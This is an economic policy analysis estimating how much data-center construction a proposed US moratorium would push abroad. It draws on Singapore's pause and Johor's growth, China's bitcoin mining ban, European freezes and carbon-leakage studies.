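Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam have frozen new data centers, and in 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, which also uses buildings full of computers that consume a lot of electricity. Singapore's pause is the closest match to the US proposal, and the move abroad that it caused took years. Mining left China within months, and economists have measured how much of it resumed in other countries.

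### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019 while it worked out how the industry could grow without breaking the country's climate commitments. It lifted the pause in 2022 (Linklaters, *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*). In 2021, Singapore had more than 70 data centers with a combined capacity of about 1,000 megawatts (Rajah & Tann Asia, *Building Green Data Centres*, 2022). It added about 150 megawatts a year between 2015 and 2020 (iTnews Asia, *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*). At that pace, a three-year pause would have held back about 450 megawatts.

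Singapore's pause stopped new approvals, so companies that already had approval kept building. Google opened its third Singapore data center in August 2022, and Meta expected to open one in 2023, according to JLL's *APPD Market Report Article*. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also stop half-finished projects, so it would cut construction sooner than Singapore's pause did.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometer causeway from Singapore, had only 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021, two years into the pause, according to JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025) on Johor Bahru. By February 2024 the total, including planned sites, had passed 1,500 megawatts (DC Byte, 2024). The property consultancy Knight Frank counted 5,800 megawatts in mid-2025, including 2,000 megawatts of new announcements (The Star's *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles*, 2025).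 TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* gives Knight Frank's 2026 count of running capacity.

| Date | Running in Johor | Running, under construction and planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 MW | |
| February 2024 | | Over 1,500 MW |
| Mid-2025 | 500 MW (JLL's projection for the year) | 5,800 MW |
| 2026 | 1,110 MW | |

Almost none of this growth came during the pause. Even if all of Johor's 10 megawatts in 2021 had been displaced from Singapore, they would have been about 2% of the 450 megawatts. By 2026 Johor had almost as much running capacity as Singapore's 1,118 megawatts. Anyone who measured leakage when Singapore lifted the pause would have found very little and badly underestimated Johor's growth over the next four years.

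The larger totals overstate how much capacity was running. In mid-2025, less than a tenth of Johor's 5,800 megawatts was running, if JLL's projection was about right. Most of the rest was committed or at an early stage, on campuses that developers planned to expand as demand grew, according to W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* (2025).

Analysts usually give Singapore's pause much of the credit for Johor's growth. In 2024 the credit-rating agency Moody's said Malaysia was benefiting directly from the moratorium (Bernama's *Moody's Ratings* (2024)). The research firm BMI also credited the pause, along with Johor's regulations and its cheaper electricity and labor, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore’s data centre investment prospects dim, says report*. An article carried by BeBeez gives about equal weight to Singapore's overflow and the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's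 release in November 2022. These are informed opinions, and none includes an estimate of how much of the growth the pause caused.

The timing fits both explanations. Malaysia's boom began to pick up at the end of 2022, according to EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped, benefit Johor*. That was when ChatGPT appeared, and some months after Singapore lifted the pause. But a company that gave up on Singapore in 2020 and began looking for land in Johor would also have been signing contracts at about that time.

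The pause can explain only part of Johor's growth if Singapore would otherwise have kept adding 150 megawatts a year, its old pace. At that rate, Singapore would have gained about 750 megawatts between 2021 and 2026. It gained roughly 120, a shortfall of about 630. Johor gained 1,100 over the same period, so even if the whole shortfall had moved there, more than 40% of its growth would need another cause. But Singapore might have built faster during the AI boom, in which case the shortfall was larger and could account for more of Johor's growth.

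Comparing Malaysia with Thailand and Indonesia, which also had cheap land and the same AI boom, gives another rough check. In 2022 customers took up 113 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia, much of it in Johor, compared with 25 in Thailand and 22 in Indonesia, according to Knight Frank's *Malaysia Data Centre Research Report* (2023). If Malaysia would have matched Thailand without Singapore's freeze, the freeze sent it an extra 88 megawatts, or about 60% of what Singapore had been adding each year. This probably overstates the leakage, because Malaysia had other attractions and part of its take-up was in Kuala Lumpur. But the gap has lasted, with only 0.7% of Johor's capacity vacant, compared with more than 20% in Jakarta and Bangkok.

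Some of Johor's customers may never have wanted a site in Singapore. Social media platforms took 61% of the 260 megawatts leased in the first half of 2025, according to Business Today's *Johor emerges as Southeast Asia’s fastest-growing data centre hub* (2025). Some of these platforms might have chosen Singapore if they could, but one that needed hundreds of megawatts of cheap capacity to serve the whole region might have gone to Malaysia anyway.

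Singapore also never returned to its old pace. It first limited new applications to 60 megawatts a year, and in May 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts more. Its latest provisional award, of 200 megawatts, fell well short of what companies asked for, and Fitch Ratings expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor (Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026)). Most of Johor's growth therefore came under a tight quota, after the full halt ended. If Congress replaced a US moratorium with strict limits, construction might likewise keep moving abroad.

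### Dublin and Amsterdam

Ireland's grid operator effectively blocked new data-center connections around Dublin in 2021, after warnings that the sites were straining the grid. The freeze lasted until December 2025, and new data centers must now supply their own power generation. Amsterdam paused construction for one year in 2019, then in April 2025 barred new sites and expansions until at least 2030. CNA's account of these restrictions doesn't trace the blocked projects, so it doesn't show what share of them moved abroad from either city.

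A developer can sometimes split a project instead of moving or canceling it. Since 2022 the Netherlands has allowed very large data centers in only two places, but in January 2026 Microsoft won approval for a project split into three towers, each below the size threshold. Some of the construction that such a rule appears to stop can therefore go ahead at home, and none of that is leakage. The US bill's rule on adjacent sites would make this much harder, since a developer would have to scatter small sites across the country.

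The freezes in Dublin and Amsterdam also resemble the US state freezes more than a national ban, because a company turned away from Amsterdam could look elsewhere in the Netherlands, or in Germany or Sweden, without leaving the European Union's single market. Even a full record of where the projects went would therefore be a poor guide to how many American developers would leave the US under a national ban.

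Dublin's freeze lasted more than four years, and Amsterdam's returned after a gap. Developers who remember this may doubt an American politician's promise of a short moratorium, and that doubt would make foreign sites more attractive to them.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank runs. Computers around the world check its transactions by competing to guess a number, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. This is called mining. Miners use specialized machines, which drew about 13 gigawatts of electricity worldwide in May 2021, according to *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022).

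China had dominated bitcoin mining, but its share of the world's mining power had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Bitcoin Mining Dominance Was Slipping Before the Crackdown Started*. Inner Mongolia banned mining in March 2021, other provinces followed in May and June, and the official Chinese industry had shut down by the end of June.

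The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, tracks bitcoin miners' computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses a second. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the computing power and world share of several countries. Dividing a country's computing power by its share gives the monthly world totals below. The figures for May and early July come from de Vries and colleagues.

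| Date | World computing power (EH/s) |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | 149 |
| May 2021 | 160 |
| June 2021 | 120 |
| June 27, the lowest day | 57 |
| Early July 2021 | 88 |
| August 2021 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 137 |
| December 21 | 194 |
| January 2022 | 188 |
| February 2022, the highest day | 248 |

Single-day figures exaggerate the swings in bitcoin mining's computing power, because researchers infer it from how often miners win a round, and luck affects that count on any one day. The estimate that computing power fell about 45% worldwide between May and early July is more reliable, and it matches China's share of the total before the ban. The world total returned to its earlier level about six months later.

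Bitcoin mining recovers easily after a ban because the remaining miners earn more. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network pays out the same number of bitcoins however many machines compete. If a ban removes 45% of the machines, the other 55% share the whole reward, so each earns about 1.8 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.55). That attracts new machines until profits return to normal. The paper's model predicts that computing power will eventually recover in full if the ban doesn't change bitcoin's price.

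The machines were also easy to move. They fit in shipping containers, need few workers and can run on any cheap source of power. Trucks full of machines crossed into Kazakhstan, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). In July 2021 the Beijing company Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, agreed to move a batch to a 180-megawatt coal-powered site there (Global Issues' *‘Great Mining Migration’* (2021)).

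Kazakhstan's share of world bitcoin mining rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August, and the US share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). Both countries had been gaining before China's ban. Kazakhstan had only 1.4% in September 2019 (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). The computing power of US miners grew by two-thirds between January and June 2021, before most Chinese machines could have reached Texas or Georgia.

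Kazakhstan soon ran short of power. It had started with about 3,000 megawatts to spare and some of the world's cheapest electricity, according to Fortune (2021). Its mining peaked in October 2021 at 27 EH/s, which would have used roughly 2,000 megawatts at the efficiency Cambridge assumed for that January. Repeated power failures then forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered sites. Evidently, a country with 3,000 megawatts to spare can still have trouble powering 2,000 megawatts of new computers. Canada or Malaysia could have the same problem if data centers cluster where the local grid is weak.

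Being close to China did not guarantee growth in bitcoin mining. The United States, an ocean away, gained far more than Russia, which shares a long border with China and has plenty of energy. Russia's reported computing power fell by about a third between August 2021 and January 2022. Cambridge suggests that political risk put miners off, since Russia's central bank wanted to outlaw mining.

### How much of the mining really moved

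Some of the mining never left China, so leakage was less complete than the fast recovery suggests. China's reported share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so many secret sites in a month, and thinks many had kept working and used foreign internet connections to hide where they were. The centre's *Methodology* explains that its map relies on internet addresses, which such connections disguise. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 9% of the world's mining in August, though researchers knew of no large mines in either country.

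By January 2022 China had 21% of the world's bitcoin mining power, or about 40 EH/s, which was more than half of what it had before the ban. The world total rose by 67 EH/s between August and January, and China's return equalled about three-fifths of that recovery. The United States added 28 EH/s. Mining that continues secretly in the country that banned it is not leakage, because the ban never stopped it.

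Much of the remaining growth might have happened without a ban. Worldwide computing power grew 47% in 2020 and 50% in 2022, but only 18% in 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). If it had grown 47% in 2021 too, it would have ended the year at about 210 EH/s instead of 168, so it returned to its old level but was still below the earlier trend. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues found that mining surges depend heavily on cryptocurrency prices and hardware costs, which would have changed with or without China's ban.

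Computing power also recovers faster than electricity use, because newer machines do more computing per watt. *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022) reports that Bitcoin's computing power rose 76% between January 1, 2021, and September 21, 2022, while its estimated electricity use fell 1%. AI chips also improve quickly, so leakage after a US ban could look high if analysts compared the computing power of new foreign data centers with what older chips would have delivered in the blocked ones, and much lower if they compared megawatts.

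The best estimate of leakage comes from electricity and trade records. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing four Chinese provinces that had nearly 90% of the country's bitcoin mining with provinces that had little, before and after the ban. If nothing else affected only one group, any fall in the mining provinces' electricity use relative to the others can be attributed to the ban. The paper also makes similar comparisons between American states with and without large mines.

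A study of China's ban on bitcoin mining found that it cut electricity use in four provinces by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, a constant load of about 6.4 gigawatts. China then exported more mining machines to the United States, mainly to states that already had mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Businesses in those states used more electricity, while households used no more than before. Over two years, this move offset 31% to 37% of the ban's effect.

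That range is probably too low for the world, because the calculation covers only Chinese provinces and American states. Between April 2021 and January 2022, Kazakhstan's computing power grew by roughly a quarter as much as America's. If electricity use grew in the same proportion, adding Kazakhstan would raise the leakage rate to between 39% and 47%.

Other errors could make the estimated leakage rate too low. The 6.4 gigawatts are more than China's apparent share of worldwide bitcoin mining, which would have used about 5.7 gigawatts at the time, although the provinces mined other currencies as well. If miners moved to other Chinese provinces and worked in secret, the comparison would count their move as part of the ban's effect and overstate how much mining the ban stopped, so the true leakage rate would be higher. But if something else raised business electricity use in Texas and Georgia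 after 2021, George and colleagues would have attributed some of that increase to Chinese miners, and the true rate would be lower.

A leakage rate of a third to a half is far below the full recovery that the fixed-reward model predicts. That model describes where computing power should settle if nothing else changes, but the electricity records cover two years in which prices rose and fell, machines improved and some miners stayed in China.

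### The change in emissions

De Vries and colleagues combined Cambridge's map with each country's electricity mix to estimate the carbon intensity of mining. They estimated that it rose 17%, from an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 558 grams in August 2021, while the renewable share of the electricity miners used fell from 42% to 25%. Before the ban, many miners had spent the rainy season in Sichuan and Yunnan, where hydropower was cheap. In Kazakhstan, the electricity available to them came from old, inefficient coal plants, and in the United States much of it came from natural gas.

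Later figures from Cambridge show a smaller rise. Neumueller estimated 491 grams for 2020, 532 for 2021 (8% more), and 507 for January 2022. His 2021 figure includes several months before the ban, which makes the change look smaller. De Vries and colleagues used data for August, when the map wrongly showed no mining in China. Their estimate would have been 574 grams without the mining that the map placed in Germany and Ireland.

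In August 2023 Cambridge also lowered its estimates of miners' electricity use, after finding that its model had periodically overstated it (Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*). The estimate for 2021 fell from 104 to 89 terawatt-hours, according to Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*. The revision reduces estimates of total emissions but has little effect on emissions per kilowatt-hour. Cambridge's 2025 survey of mining companies implies emissions of only about 290 grams per kilowatt-hour, with more than half of the electricity from renewable or nuclear sources. But the companies reported their own data, and firms with American operations dominated the sample, so the survey is weak evidence that the industry as a whole became that much cleaner.

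The ban could have raised emissions per kilowatt-hour without raising total emissions. The studies above assign each miner the average electricity mix of its country or region. George and colleagues instead looked at which power plants changed their output. When mining stopped in China, coal and gas plants there generated less, even in Yunnan, where renewables supply more than 80% of the power. Hydropower stations kept running, and the mining provinces sent more electricity to the rest of China. In the United States, old coal plants met most of the new demand. Across both countries, generation from fossil fuels still fell by about 0.5%, because less than half of the mining had moved.

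This also explains why predictions made before the ban were too pessimistic. Ibañez and colleagues describe a model by Sang and colleagues in which a Chinese ban would either cut worldwide mining emissions by 0.2% or raise them by 4.4%, depending on where miners went. Sang and colleagues assumed in both cases that all the mining would move somewhere.

### How a US ban would differ

| Difference | Singapore's pause | China's mining ban | A US ban | Effect on US leakage |
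|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 150 MW a year | About 6 GW | 10 GW a year in the earlier example | Lower |
| Equipment | New buildings and their computers | Finished machines that owners could truck away | New buildings, power plants and chips | Lower than for mining |
| Distance | One kilometer to Johor | Next door to Kazakhstan, an ocean from the US | Next door to Canada and Mexico, an ocean from most other hosts | Slightly lower than for Singapore |
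| Chips | Singapore didn't restrict exports to Johor | A Chinese company made most of the machines, and China let them leave | The US can refuse export licenses | Much lower, if the US enforces its rules |

**Size.** Johor took several years to build as much data center capacity as a large American developer might want on a single campus. At Singapore's old pace, adding the 10 gigawatts that a US ban might block in one year would take more than 60 years. China's ban on bitcoin mining is closer in scale to a US ban. A leakage rate of 31% to 37% means that the United States took in roughly 2 gigawatts of mining within two years, but it had one of the largest electricity grids in the world, and mining machines can run in simple sheds. AI data centers are harder to build, so the top of the earlier estimate for a US ban, 4 gigawatts across all host countries by the end of 2028, looks difficult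 to reach.

A US ban would also leave other countries with a smaller base to expand from than China's ban on bitcoin mining did. When China shut down its mines, other countries had more than half of the world's mining power and would have had to nearly double it to replace China's share. In early 2026, only 22% of new AI compute went to countries other than the United States.

AI data centers would be harder to move abroad than bitcoin mines were. A Chinese miner with a warehouse of idle machines lost money every day and could restart as soon as the machines reached a cheap power supply. A US ban would leave existing data centers open, so developers would have fewer idle machines and less reason to hurry. They could send new chips abroad almost as easily as miners sent their machines, but they would need new buildings, cooling and power supplies there. These differences would reduce leakage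 most in the first two years. After five years, developers would have had time to build the facilities abroad, as companies did in Johor.

Owners of flexible equipment can also put it to other uses at home. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to a system that doesn't need mining. Owners of the mining machines, which used general-purpose graphics chips, began mining other currencies, and George and colleagues estimate that this undid about 30% of the electricity savings. American companies could likewise put new AI chips into older data centers, if courts allowed it.

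**Distance.** Engineers who live in Singapore can work in Johor, and users notice no extra delay. Canada and Mexico offer American companies some of the same advantages, but Finland, Malaysia and the Gulf do not. Distance would therefore reduce leakage a little, but hardly at all for frontier training. Russia's experience suggests that trust in the host government matters more.

**Control over chips.** China banned bitcoin mining but allowed the machines to be exported, so George and colleagues could track them through customs records. The US government already licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and the export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would go further. If officials enforced that ban, a finished data center in Alberta would have no chips to run, and leakage could be well below a third. If they approved exports freely, the US case would no longer differ from China's in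 this respect.

Two further differences could push leakage up. A gigawatt data center is much harder to hide than a shed of mining machines, so American companies couldn't evade the ban as many Chinese miners did, and those that wanted to keep growing would have to build abroad. Also, miners compete for a fixed number of bitcoins, whereas spending on AI can rise or fall. If computing power became scarce and AI laboratories spent more to stay ahead of one another, foreign sites would become even more profitable than mines outside China did in 2021. If customers responded to higher prices by spending less, companies would have less incentive to build abroad than miners had.

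## What carbon-leakage research finds and how far it applies

China's bitcoin ban is a single case, and an unusual one because miners compete for a fixed reward. Climate policy offers many more cases. Since the 1990s, some governments have charged companies for their carbon emissions while others haven't, and economists have tried to measure the resulting carbon leakage. Most of their estimates concern a modest price on emissions, which a company can pay and keep operating, whereas a moratorium would not let a company build at any price. This limits how far a supporter of a moratorium could cite the estimates as evidence that little construction would move, even though many are well below the 31% to 37% measured after the mining ban.

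Much of the research covers carbon markets, also called emissions trading systems. A government issues a limited number of permits, companies must hand one in for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and trading sets the price. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reports that by 2025 there were 38 such markets, covering about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

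### How climate policy can raise emissions abroad

If a country charges its steel mills for carbon emissions, its steel becomes more expensive, customers buy more from foreign mills, and those mills burn more coal. Clausing and colleagues (2025) simulated carbon taxes on steel and aluminum and found that a tax with no protection at the border reduces world supply and raises world prices. Foreign mills then sell more steel at a higher price.

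Companies may also build their next plant abroad. Existing mills stay open, so trade figures hardly change at first, but over ten or twenty years the industry grows abroad while its domestic plants age.

Emissions can leak even if no steel crosses a border and no company moves. When a country's steel mills use less coal, the world price of coal falls, and power stations elsewhere burn more of it. Economists usually consider this fuel-price channel the largest source of leakage, according to *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013).

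A carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad. It rewards companies for inventing cleaner methods, which foreign producers may adopt. Companies also need capital and workers to cut their emissions, and if they draw these away from polluters elsewhere, those polluters produce less. When these effects outweigh the ones that raise emissions abroad, the leakage rate is negative. The lowest rate in the simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed was about −8%.

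### What simulations predict

Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 simulation studies dated 2004 to 2012. Most of the studies used a model of the world economy that calculates how prices and trade flows change when a group of countries cuts its emissions, typically by 20%. Leakage was usually between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%.

Those figures assume no border adjustment, which is a charge on imports meant to match the carbon price that domestic producers pay. If making a ton of steel emits two tons of carbon dioxide and the domestic carbon price is $50 a ton, an importer would pay $100 per ton of steel. With a border adjustment, mean leakage was 6%. When Branger and Quirion held the other assumptions constant, the charge lowered leakage by about 6 percentage points. It lowered leakage most when it applied to every industry instead of only the most energy-intensive.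 Some leakage remained in most of the whole-economy models, because a charge on imported steel doesn't stop foreign power stations from buying cheaper coal.

The newer review, by Chen and colleagues, covers 25 simulation studies of carbon markets and found more leakage, with a mean of 27% and a range from −8% to 90%. Its sample includes more models of single industries and energy markets, which gave rates about 17 points higher than whole-economy models. Branger and Quirion had found the opposite, with whole-economy models about 6 points higher, though only 13% of their estimates came from other kinds of model. The choice of model can evidently change the estimate by as much as a border adjustment does, so the gap between 14% and 27% is weak evidence about actual leakage.

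The two reviews do agree that leakage falls as the policy covers more of the world's emissions. Chen and colleagues estimate that each additional 10 percentage points of coverage lowers the leakage rate by nearly 5 points. They cite a simulation by Paroussos and colleagues in which the part of leakage caused by lost competitiveness dropped from 28% to 3% when China joined the European Union's effort, because few large competitors remained outside.

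This result suggests that a US ban would cause less leakage than a ban by a small country, because relatively few builders would be outside it. The United States receives 78% of new AI compute. By comparison, Europe produced 15% of the world's emissions in 2004, and the rich countries plus China, without Russia, produced 71%.

### What happened after real policies

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for a group of mostly rich countries and none for developing countries such as China. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) estimated the carbon emitted abroad to make each country's imports. Countries chose whether to accept limits, and those that did may have differed in other ways, so they adjusted for this. The published version reports that binding limits raised the carbon in a country's imports from countries without limits by about 8%, and that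 those imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive.

A leakage rate compares the extra emissions abroad with the cut at home, so an 8% rise in imported carbon isn't an 8% leakage rate. A later comparison by Felbermayr (2018) gives a better idea of the scale. Kyoto reduced emissions inside the committed countries but had no detectable effect on their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes, wherever it was made. Taken literally, this result means that imports replaced most of the emissions these countries cut, which would be far more leakage than most simulations predict. But the comparison is between 1995–2000 and 2004–2007, and China joined the World Trade Organization in between. The statistical method was meant to separate Kyoto's effect from other changes, but it is hard to be sure that it removed all of the effect of China's export boom.

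By contrast, research on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, has mostly found no evidence of leakage. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2017) measured trade flows both in money and in the carbon emitted to make the goods. They tested four measures of how strict the policy was for each industry and found no evidence of leakage. Chen and colleagues also found no significant effect when they pooled the most reliable studies of carbon markets and international trade, but only three studies qualified.

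For investment, by contrast, Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies and found that carbon markets did push companies to invest in places without them. Research they cite on French and German firms found a stronger effect in industries that trade a lot and can move easily. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, also covered in the review, found that the overall effect was small.

*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (2025), published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates leakage for 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median leakage rate is about 3%, but the average is 14% because a few industries in particular countries have very high rates. Small open economies and metal producers are the most exposed. Carbon taxes and carbon markets caused the leakage, while regulations that set no price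 tended to make imports less carbon-intensive. The finding about regulations is weak support for a moratorium, because imports can become less carbon-intensive without decreasing.

### Why observed leakage is usually smaller

European companies often didn't pay the full price of their emissions, because officials gave many free permits to the industries most likely to leave during the first three phases of the EU carbon market, which ended in 2020. Carbon prices were also low for much of that time. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2026), thinks low prices and protective measures can explain why researchers have found so little leakage. It adds that plants are hard to move and that many other factors influence where companies build.

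Low prices can't be the whole explanation. Carbon prices in China's trial markets averaged only about $5 a ton, yet Chen and colleagues found that the markets led companies to invest elsewhere and shift emissions to sister firms.

Researchers may also miss leakage that did occur. Trade studies compare industries that face a carbon price with industries that don't, so if the policy makes coal cheaper everywhere, both groups benefit and the comparison shows no difference. Simulations include this effect. The absence of leakage in European trade data is therefore good evidence about leakage through lost sales, but hardly any evidence about leakage through fuel prices.

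Simulations can also underestimate leakage. Many modelers assume that capital can't move between countries, which rules out the investment leakage that researchers have observed. A moratorium on new data centers would mainly affect investment, so neither the trade studies nor the standard models measure the kind of leakage that matters most here.

### Companies that already operate in several places

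Five hyperscalers hold most of the world's AI compute and already run data centers in many countries. The most comparable carbon-leakage studies are therefore those of companies that had plants both inside and outside the area covered by a new rule.

California began charging large industrial plants for carbon in 2013. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, tracked 2,806 plants of 511 listed companies across the United States from 2010 to 2015. They separated companies that could borrow easily from those short of cash. The companies short of cash cut emissions at their California plants by 33% relative to their plants elsewhere. In other states, their emissions rose by 29% relative to those of similar companies with no plants in California. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21%, so leakage for this group exceeded 100%.

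The carbon price that caused this was only about $12 a ton. It cost a typical cash-constrained company with high emissions about $20 million, or 9% of its tax bill. But only 70 companies in the sample had plants both in California and elsewhere, and about half of them were cash-constrained, so the result is based on a few dozen companies. These companies also moved work between American states, which is easier than moving it abroad.

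Companies with easy access to money didn't shift anything. Their California plants remained profitable after they had paid for permits, and a company that can finance every profitable plant has no reason to cut back at any of them. Hyperscalers look much more like these companies, but that reason for staying doesn't apply to a ban. A new data center in Ohio would earn nothing under a moratorium because nobody could build it.

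By the same reasoning, a ban would lead a hyperscaler to add a foreign site only if that site had been competing with a US one for something scarce. A hyperscaler with unlimited money and supplies would already have built every foreign site worth building, so losing a site in Ohio would change nothing in Finland. In the California case, sites competed for cash. A hyperscaler's sites compete for chips and customers, because the same chip can't go to both Ohio and Alberta, and a laboratory that has rented a cluster in one doesn't need an identical cluster in the other. In this respect, a rich hyperscaler would behave like the cash-constrained companies.

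Those companies could also move production quickly because they had similar plants partly idle in other states. Hyperscalers have few idle data centers abroad, so they would have to build new ones first.

*Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studied carbon leakage between countries, using the emissions that 1,970 large companies reported for each country where they operated between 2008 and 2015. Companies whose home country's environmental policy was stricter by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much countries differ, emitted 29% less at home and up to 43% more abroad. Their total emissions were about 14% lower.

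These percentages apply to different totals, but they imply a rough leakage rate. If all three describe the same average company, about 79% of its emissions were originally at home. For every 100 tons it originally emitted, it would have cut 23 at home and added 9 abroad, a leakage rate of about 39%. When Ben-David and colleagues also counted work that companies outsourced to others, total emissions fell only half as much. Leakage would then be about 70% by the same arithmetic, although they warn that the outsourcing data are unreliable. The companies reported their own emissions, and those in strict countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to policy.

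Ben-David and colleagues also found that stricter policy at home led companies to shift emissions abroad, but looser policy abroad had no measurable effect in attracting them. If hyperscalers behave similarly, a US ban could send data centers to countries with strict environmental rules as well as to lenient ones.

Not every study of this kind finds leakage. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) examined whether the EU carbon market changed where multinationals emit. According to Chen and colleagues, the study found no significant shift within companies. Free permits may again be part of the reason, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would give hyperscalers nothing similar.

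### The same channels for data centers

**Lost sales** would matter little at first because few foreign data centers have the spare chips to take over American work. This channel would grow stronger later because computing is easy to deliver over long distances. Simulated leakage rises when modelers assume that customers switch readily between domestic and foreign products, and a training run in Finland is a close substitute for one in Texas. Leakage is also higher for electricity than for most goods, and buyers can get electricity from elsewhere almost instantly. In a simulation included in the newer review, Caron and colleagues estimated leakage from California's carbon market at 45%.

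Investment would be the main channel, because the bill stops new sites but leaves working data centers open. The climate research applies here because Chen and colleagues found the clearest effect in investment. Expensive plants usually move less readily, but most of a data center's cost is chips, which are easy to ship.

**Fuel prices** correspond to the prices of chips, turbines and capital in the data center case, because a moratorium would free those resources for builders abroad. When US power plants switched from coal to gas, for example, mining companies exported more coal. Daubanes and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, estimated leakage at 42% but noted that these exports, together with greater gas production worldwide, might raise the total above 100%.

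The strength of this channel depends on how manufacturers respond to losing their American customers. A chip factory costs about as much to own whether or not it is busy, so in the first year or two its owner would probably cut prices before cutting output, and more chips would go abroad. Most suppliers have long waiting lists, though, and these might shrink well before prices fell. Over a longer period, manufacturers could cancel new factories, leaving fewer chips worldwide. Capital is less certain to move abroad, because a hyperscaler could either spend its unused Ohio budget in Canada or return the money to shareholders.

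Leakage can happen through this channel without any American company relocating. For example, a French cloud company that had been waiting for Nvidia chips might get them a year sooner, and any data center it built only because of that would count as leakage. Surveys of American developers' plans would miss it.

**Negative leakage**, in which a domestic restriction also reduces the restricted activity abroad, seems less likely than in climate policy. Companies that face a carbon price need extra capital and workers to cut emissions, whereas a moratorium would free up capital and workers. American laboratories short of compute might develop more efficient training methods, which foreign laboratories would eventually copy. That could mean fewer foreign data centers, or more if cheaper AI attracted many more users. A slowdown in American AI could also reduce construction abroad, because customers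 in Europe and Asia would need less computing power if the next generation of models arrived late.

Border adjustment would be hard to copy for a data center ban. A carbon price gives officials an amount to charge on imports, but a ban sets no price. The equivalent would be to stop Americans from using any foreign data center built after the ban began. That rule would be harder to enforce than a charge on imported steel, because officials can't easily tell which data center produced a chatbot's answer. It also wouldn't stop chips once meant for US data centers from going to foreign ones that serve foreign customers.

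### Why a ban can leak more than a price

The carbon prices in these studies are tiny relative to the value of a data center. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running all year causes about 3.5 million tons of emissions. At California's $12 a ton, that would cost $42 million a year, or about $0.5 billion over twelve years. That is less than a tenth of the $5.4 billion cost of waiting out a one-year ban in the Carnegie study's model. A moratorium might well lead a company to leave the country even if a carbon price would not.

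A stricter policy doesn't always have a higher leakage rate, because it also stops more activity at home. Branger and Quirion describe two simulations in which Europe cuts its emissions by 10%, 20% or 30%. As the cuts deepen, the leakage rate rises from 15% to 21% in one simulation and falls from 32% to 27% in the other. Neither simulation tested anything close to a total ban.

Carbon leakage rates also understate how much production moves abroad. Suppose a carbon price cuts a steel industry's emissions by 10 tons, 6 because mills become cleaner and 4 because they make less steel. If foreign mills replace half of the lost steel and emit as much per ton as the domestic mills did, they add 2 tons. The carbon leakage rate is 20%, but half of the lost production has moved. A company can't respond to a construction ban by building a cleaner data center, so all of the reduction comes from lost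 construction. In this example, the figure to compare with a ban would be 50%. This is the best reason not to apply the usual leakage rates of 5% to 25% directly to data centers.

### What limits on production suggest

A ban on oil drilling is closer to a moratorium than a carbon price is, because it stops production directly. When one country stops pumping oil, the world price rises, other producers pump more and customers buy less. The more that foreign producers respond compared with customers, the higher the leakage:

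leakage rate = (s × F) ÷ (s × F + d × W)

Here s is the percentage by which foreign producers raise output when the price rises 1%, and d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. F is foreign output and W is world output, both before the ban. When a small oil producer restricts its output, F is almost the same as W. For new AI compute, F is only 22% of W if the ban stops all US additions. Nobody has good estimates of s and d for data centers, so the values below are illustrations.

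| Response to a 1% price rise | Leakage if a small oil producer stops | Leakage if the US stops adding AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign output up 0.5%, purchases down 1% | 33% | 10% |
| Foreign output up 1%, purchases down 1% | 50% | 18% |
| Foreign output up 3%, purchases down 1% | 75% | 40% |
| Foreign output up 3%, purchases down 0.5% | 86% | 57% |

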